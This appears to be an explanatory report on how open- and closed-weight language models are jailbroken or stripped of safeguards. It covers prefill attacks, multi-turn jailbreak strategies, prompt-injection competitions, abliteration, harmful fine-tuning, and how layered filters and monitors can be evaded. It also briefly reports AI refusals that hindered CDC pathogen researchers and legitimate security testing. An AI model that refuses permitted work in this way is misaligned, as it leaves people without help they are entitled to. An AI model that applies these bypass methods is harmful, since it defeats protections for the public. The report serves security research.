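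Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, that supplying the model's first words sometimes produced harmful behaviour. This was possible for developers using the API but not for users of the Claude.ai chat window. Anthropic has since removed the feature from its 4.6 models, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that its newest models also return an error when a developer tries to prefill an answer. The guide recommends using instructions in the system prompt instead.

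The change did not reach every closed model at once. In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and all the Gemini models they tested still accepted a supplied opening. Several cloud services may sell the same closed model, so its provider has to make sure each one enforces the block.

Where the block is in place, it stops this attack completely, even on open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered up to 90% of harmful requests when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran it themselves, but on Amazon Bedrock the interface kept every supplied opening from reaching the same model. Such a block can protect a whole commercial service, but it doesn't protect downloaded copies, so anyone can get around Amazon's by downloading Llama and running it without one. A company that offers an open model to its own customers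 can add the same check, but Do warns that common programs for running such models, including Ollama and vLLM, leave it out by default.

The setting rejects a request whose last message is the beginning of the model's answer, but it does not necessarily reject invented answers earlier in the conversation. The attack by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues that succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 relied on such answers. Most of the successes in Trend Micro's test also came from variants with invented earlier messages, so a provider that blocks only this kind of last message may still be exposed to part of that attack.

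Closed services can also have a weakness that open models lack. Panfilov and colleagues recovered reasoning text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide from their customers. The attack stopped working after they reported it.

For a downloaded model, the defence has to be in the weights. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a study from May 2026, describes one way to extend refusal training further into the answer. It reports that, across three models, the method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as a standard training method did, and improved resistance to supplied openings. The effect remained strong 20 to 100 tokens into the answer, where the effect of ordinary refusal training has usually faded.

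Another approach checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's internal state can reveal that an answer has become harmful, even as the model continues writing it. The signal is clearest when the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer. A provider can build this check into its service, but someone running a private copy can leave it out. Deeper refusal training, by contrast, is included in the downloaded model. It makes prefilling harder for people who use the model unmodified, but it doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning the refusals away.

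## The same company's tests of eight open and fifteen closed models

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment that also sells security software, has tested both open and closed models with a broad mix of attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) covered eight open models, and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covered 15 closed ones. Multi-turn attacks succeeded an average of 64% of the time on the open models and about 28% on the closed ones. But the two groups' results overlap, and the tests differed in so many ways that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

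### How Cisco ran the tests

For the single-turn test of open models, Chang and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts at random from Cisco's private collection, sent them to every model and scored each reply as a success or a failure. An attack succeeded if the model produced harmful content, revealed something private such as its system prompt, or otherwise ignored its restrictions.

For the multi-turn test, the company used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to pursue 96 forbidden aims. It read each of the target model's replies before writing its next message, and conversations averaged five to ten turns. It used five strategies: escalating gradually, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, role-play, deliberate ambiguity, and rewording whatever the target had refused. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attack had achieved its aim.

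Conley and Chang analysed the same five strategies in the closed-model study. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, or about 466 per model. Their 15 entries cover 14 models, because they tested Grok 4.1 Fast both with and without reasoning.

### Success in one turn and over several

The table shows about half of the models from the two studies, with the most easily broken over several turns at the top.

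| Model | Weights | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Closed | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Open | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | Closed | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Open | 6.35% | 39.66% |
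| Nova Micro (Amazon) | Closed | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | Open | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | Closed | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Single-turn attacks succeeded against the open models 13.11% of the time on average, and the rate was no higher than 22% for any open model. The rates for the closed models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and at least five of the 15 closed entries had higher rates than every open model.

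Over several turns, the open models' rates averaged 64.21% and ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%. The closed models' rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, and ten of the 15 entries had lower rates than Gemma 3 1B, the most resistant open model. The open model had the higher rate in 105 of the 120 possible pairs of an open model and a closed entry. Most of the exceptions involve Grok or Gemini 3 Pro.

Chang and colleagues write that multi-turn attacks on open models succeed 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones, but by their published rates, the range is 1.7 to 8.5 times. The increase was as steep on some closed models, including GPT-5.4, where the success rate rose ninefold. Cisco concludes that leading open and closed models share a weakness to multi-turn attacks.

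Attacks on Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, succeeded less often over several turns than in one. For Nova Micro, the success rate was 64.91% in one turn and 30.85% over several. This is probably because the two tests used different kinds of requests, not because a longer conversation made the model more careful. The single-turn attacks on closed models succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the aim involved murder, but only 4% of the time when it involved bomb threats. A model that readily swears but refuses more serious requests could produce Nova's pattern. Because the requests differed, the increases on other models may not be entirely due to the extra turns either.

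Cisco also suggests that multi-turn attacks gain the most on models from companies that publicly stress capability over safety. Google's results fit this explanation poorly. Chang and colleagues credit the company's attention to safety for the small increase on Gemma 3 1B, about 11 percentage points, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of any closed model, at 55 points. Gemma 3 1B also has only about a billion weights, and a model that small may fail to write what an attacker wants even when it doesn't refuse.

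The cleanest comparison in either study is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, because only the reasoning setting changed. Switching on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. That 44.83-point drop is larger than the gap of about 37 points between the open and closed groups' averages. People who use an app built on Grok usually can't tell which setting its developer chose. But reasoning doesn't protect every model, as the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test of the hand-written template showed.

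### What a low rate means when an attacker keeps trying

Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to only 2.19% of single prompts. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0219)^{30}\approx 0.49.$$

Real attempts are not independent. A rate of 2.19% means about 44 of the 2,006 prompts worked. Suppose those 44 worked every time and the others never did. An attacker who picked one prompt at random and sent it 30 times would still have a 2.19% chance of success. Sending 30 different prompts would raise the chance that at least one worked to about 49%, but the prompts ask for different things, so the one that worked might produce profanity when the attacker wanted malicious code.

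Actual models fall between these extremes because their answers are partly random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers from open models to each of a set of unchanged requests. By the stricter of two judges, half the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan shows the same unevenness in closed models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models, through emails, web pages and code. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attempts on the three Claude models succeeded 0.5% to 1.3% of the time. When the organisers repeated attacks that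 had already worked on a Claude model, at least half worked on it again, so reusing an attack was easier than finding one.

Attackers also learn as they go, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In the competition, successes against several models began to come faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an approach that had worked. The 49% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for a determined attacker. Some testers instead measure the money or expert time needed to break a model.

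Repeated attempts can also hide differences between models, since models that differ a good deal on the first attempt can look almost equally weak by the tenth. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested one collection of multi-turn attacks on five models, some open and some closed. Within ten attempts, the success rate exceeded 88% on every model according to one automated judge and 78% according to another.

### Why the gap may not come from openness

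Cisco tested both open and closed models from OpenAI. Over several turns, its attacks succeeded 39.66% of the time on the open gpt-oss-20b and 24.68% of the time on the closed GPT-5.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because gpt-oss-20b is a small model from 2025 and GPT-5.4 was a newer flagship. Size alone doesn't explain the gap either, because attacks succeeded less often on the smaller closed models GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano (about 12% each) than on the flagship.

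Cisco later retested gpt-oss-20b and got much higher rates. Its *How safe are gpt-oss safeguard models* reports a single-turn rate of 14.17%, up from 6.35%, and a multi-turn rate of 79.59%, up from 39.66%. Downloaded weights do not change, so the difference must come from the attacks, the scoring or the way Cisco ran the model. The 40-point difference in the multi-turn rate is more than twice the gap between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.4.

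The two main studies also used different prompts. Chang and colleagues sampled theirs at random, while Conley and Chang used a set that Cisco had assembled partly from prompts known to succeed often, which probably raised the closed models' rates. But most of the closed models were newer, and their makers had had more time to train them against known attacks, which probably lowered those rates.

It is also unclear how many multi-turn attacks were used to calculate each open model's rate. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all eight models, but 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations for a single model.

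Scoring is another source of doubt. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the multi-turn attacks on open models, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may include false positives and negatives. Conley and Chang used Cisco's existing success labels without rechecking them. Results can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks written in languages that are rare in training data, and found a success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model applied stricter instructions. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which rebuilt several multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts, also found that the judge and the number of attempts allowed substantially affected success rates.

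Neither study measured finished products. Conley and Chang tested the closed models without the system prompts and filters that a company might add, though some protection may have remained. In describing a public ranking that Cisco launched in March 2026, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warn that some cloud services apply filters that customers cannot switch off. There, a low rate of successful attacks partly reflects the service rather than the model.

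Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests models and filters their inputs and outputs, and it uses its findings to argue that companies need such protection. It benefits from high attack success rates for both open and closed models, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

### The same attacks on open and closed models

Tests that use the same attacks on both groups avoid some of these problems. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three open DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When the models worked as agents with tools, R1-0528 was on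 average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

CAISI, however, compared countries, not open and closed models. Its American group consisted of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, which is open, so an open model contributed to the low American figure. The announcement is also partly political, quoting the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

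The Gray Swan competition allows a broader comparison. Afterwards, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The open Kimi models received only 2,449 of them because they cannot read images. The results for seven of the models were as follows.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
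| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

The most resistant models were closed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier did worse than either version of Kimi K2. The selected attacks put some models at a disadvantage because they include ones that people had developed on those models. Nobody attacked Gemini 3 Pro or the non-reasoning version of Kimi K2 during the competition, which may have lowered their rates. The paper's authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

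A newer ranking of 31 open and closed models by how well they resist attack, in F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), shows a similar mixture. F5 Labs is the research arm of a company that also sells security products. Anthropic's closed models took the first four places, and Nvidia's open Nemotron-3 Ultra came fifth, almost level with Claude Opus 5. The closed Grok 4.5 came last. The open models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash were among the ten most capable models but ranked between 22nd and 28th for security. F5 Labs concludes that the mismatch between capability and security depends on the particular model, not its licence.

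GLM-5.2 did better in a government test published in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, designed to hijack agents through emails, calendar entries and documents, worked on the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

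Unlike Cisco, CAISI tested the closed models with their filters on, as the public uses them, and the open models without any filters. This realistically compares what an attacker would face, but it cannot show how much of a closed model's resistance comes from the model itself and how much from its filters.

The jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 also depended heavily on the task. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it, without a malicious framing, to develop working exploits for known flaws in a web browser's code, it never refused in ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, with or without a jailbreak.

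Kimi K3, which had resisted the hand-written template well, shows the same problem. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American government evaluation found the model helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without objection. A low jailbreak rate offers little protection when a model gives this kind of help without being jailbroken.

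CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse open models, because its tests used only prompts and did not remove the models' refusal training.

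## Removing the safeguards of open models

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and then ask directly for help it would have refused, without a jailbreak. Removing them takes some skill and computing time, but one person can do it and share the altered copy with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

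### What the holder changes and what it costs

Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the filters and monitoring, but refusals are trained into the weights and take more work to remove.

One way to remove an open model's safeguards is to fine-tune it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. It leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a few dozen examples can be enough to undo it. A common shortcut is to train a small set of added weights instead of the billions of existing ones, which makes fine-tuning much cheaper.

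A technique called abliteration removes a model's safeguards without retraining it. A model represents each request internally as a pattern of numbers, and in many models one feature of that pattern largely determines whether the model refuses. Abliteration suppresses this feature, which removes the signal to refuse but leaves the model able to interpret and answer the request.

Anthropic tried removing the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the official version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After abliteration it refused only 6% of them, and a lighter version refused 14%. Anthropic's account of the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,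 2026), reports that simple techniques that didn't alter the weights got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others can check the result because the weights are public.

### The Waterloo study

In a broader test, researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada, FAR.AI and other institutions successfully tampered with all 21 open models they tried (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, *TamperBench*, 2026). The university publicised the work in August 2026 in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

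The models were smaller than the announcement's title suggests. All had at most 8 billion weights and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Eight were base models, which continue text but have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

Hossain and colleagues used nine attacks. Most fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one left the weights alone and disturbed the model's internal numbers while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that left the model's abilities largely intact. If $m$ is the original model and $m_a$ the model after an attack with settings $a$, the program looked for

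$$\max_a S(m_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(m_a)\ge 0.9\,U(m).$$

Here $U$ is the score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and $S$ is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer scores higher on $S$ if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing, whether or not it is correct.

The condition on $U$ matters because careless tampering can severely damage a model's abilities. When the researchers dropped the condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but still be of little use to a criminal.

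Even with the condition, the worst attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. For the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the score reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral's chat model already scored 0.64 before any attack, so it had few safeguards to remove. The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples.

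Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though much less. A hospital or company that adapts an open model to its own work can therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

The researchers ran a few preliminary attacks on two larger models. With only 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Their larger size did not protect the models in these attacks, and Anthropic's result for the much larger GLM-5.3 suggests the same.

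FAR.AI also compares released models with the same models after someone has removed their safeguards. It calls the difference the safety gap and finds that the gap is growing over time.

### Attempts to make weights resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to train models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for keeping its refusals. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the internal processes that lead to harmful answers.

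These defences mostly failed in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. The Llama model hardened with TAR did best, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly the level of random guessing, but these models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. Four others made almost no difference to harmfulness on the two chat models. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

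Some of these methods were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept any model below 0.82. Such methods may be useful against accidents and low-effort attempts, but not against someone determined to remove the refusals.

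Published claims about tamper-resistant defences have often been too optimistic. Developers report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited by Hossain and colleagues. The developer of an open model also has to make its defences strong enough before release, because attackers can then work on the same weights for years.

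A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot explain it, even if it doesn't refuse to answer. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss.

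The approach seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

### GLM-5.2 and the requests it never refused

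Removing safeguards matters less if the original model seldom refuses. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

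CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but not neutrally worded ones. This is compatible with SaferAI's result if SaferAI's tasks also looked like ordinary technical work. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on stated bad intent than on dangerous content, and an attacker can easily leave the intent out.

SaferAI put GLM-5.2's abilities in both fields only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison with Claude in hacking is uncertain because Claude's refusals kept SaferAI from getting a full set of results. Such refusals would also frustrate a security team doing legitimate work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an intrusion.

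Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company was more cautious with GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Even so, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

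Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune a copy. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the copy on its own computers, and the customer uses it through the API.

FAR.AI found that jailbreak-tuning works through such services too. Its bulletin *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports harmfulness scores close to 100% on the closed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as on the open DeepSeek-R1. Keeping the weights secret gave the two closed models almost no protection from this attack.

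Providers can respond in ways that the developer of an open model cannot. They can add safety examples to the customer's data, test and repair the altered copy before the customer uses it, filter its answers, or delete it and close the account. Screening the uploaded data is not enough, because attackers can disguise harmful examples or hide a few among many harmless ones. A provider can also decline to sell fine-tuning for its most capable models, so that customers cannot remove those models' safeguards this way. The FAR.AI bulletin describes fixes that OpenAI and Google made after other tests, but none to their fine-tuning services.

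### How long a closed safeguard keeps a capability out of reach

Even good safeguards on a closed model don't stop an attacker who can get the same help from an open one. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

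On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

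NIST and the research group Epoch AI have each estimated how GLM-5.3 compares with closed models in cyber ability. The Straits Times reports NIST's estimate in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Lee and Barry give Epoch AI's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), also from Epoch AI, averages the lag in general ability since January 2026. The engineer Sebastian Raschka published his own calculation of the general lag in December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which HeadTopics summarises in Japanese in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

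| Estimate | What it covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
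| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they measure different skills. Open models can come close to closed ones in general ability and still be further behind in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, in addition to its figures for hacking and general ability.

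The lag between closed and open models also depends on the date of the count. Raschka measures it from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open one on a fixed general index. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. At release, the lags of the other open models in the summary ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

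Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. If a company restricts its strongest model to selected customers, open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The choice of test questions can also change the estimated lag by months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or not. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had kept private.

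None of this fully explains why NIST and Epoch AI differ by two to three months on the same model. They combine different hacking tests into their overall scores, and no single number of months applies to all hacking.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just made a big advance. CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. But on a test of building exploits for Chrome's code, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

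Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat this advance. GLM-5.3 came close the next month, building complete Chrome exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore kept this ability from the public for less than five months. GLM-5.3 still trails in longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

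Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview used the delay to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

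Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. AISI points out that this is a benefit as well as a risk, because no company can change or discontinue a model that people run themselves.

For many attackers, the practical delay is longer than any of these estimates because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla describes running it on at least 64 specialised chips. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Someone with only a home computer has to wait for smaller models to catch up, which took a year or less when Epoch AI measured it in August 2025.

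## The cost of breaking four closed models

In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated the cost of getting past the safeguards on four companies' leading closed models. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues think the difference comes from layered safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving for more than a year.

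### How the layers work together

The familiar defenses are refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. Providers can also add two main kinds of monitor. One checks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A user may get past an output filter by asking for the answer in code, but the hidden reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style and may show the harmful content openly. The other kind, often called a probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the model as it works. Timm and colleagues expect probes to be harder to fool than text filters in many cases, because these numbers reflect how the model interprets the request, not just its wording.

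A harmful request has to get past every layer in the same attempt. Let $q_1$ be the chance that it passes the input filter, $q_2$ the chance that the model then complies, and $q_3$ the chance that the answer passes the output filter. The attack succeeds with probability

$$P=q_1\,q_2\,q_3.$$

If an attack has a 10% chance of passing each of three layers, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But $q_3$ is the chance of passing the third layer after passing the first two, and it can be far higher than the chance for attacks in general. A cipher that hides the request from one filter may also hide the answer from another, so the second filter adds almost no protection. Layers that examine different things, such as the text and the model's internal activations, are less likely to fail together.

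Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make, so they matter most against methods that need many tries. OpenAI banned accounts after hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*.

Each layer also stops some harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of them, independently of one another, users lose

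$$1-0.99^3\approx 3\%.$$

Layering defenses is a good trade-off in principle, because an attacker's chances of getting past each layer multiply to a smaller number, while the false alarms only add up. The false alarms can still block a lot of legitimate work in biology, where medicine and weapons draw on the same knowledge. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

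A test that counts only refusals would give its top score to a model that refused everything. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers. FAR.AI's leaderboard has no such check, so it cannot show how often the most resistant models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

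### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways to present the harmful request, such as placing it inside a fictional document. The rest are additions, disguises and follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced attacker put together by hand.

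The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the reason for asking. Outside experts reviewed these questions. The other half of the requests openly state a harmful aim.

To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on only eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. A combination counted as universal for a domain only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72, so one that worked on 70% of chemical weapons requests did not count.

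| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 built by hand | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of a first find, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

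On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's hand-built combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The hand-built attacks worked best on the same models and domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

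### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which the researchers got by dividing the whole cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back gives the totals:

$$63\times \$58=\$3{,}654,\qquad 18\times \$278=\$5{,}004.$$

FAR.AI therefore spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues separately estimate the cost of finding the first one. They assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to confirm that they work reliably. They also correct for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks. The table's last column gives the resulting ranges.

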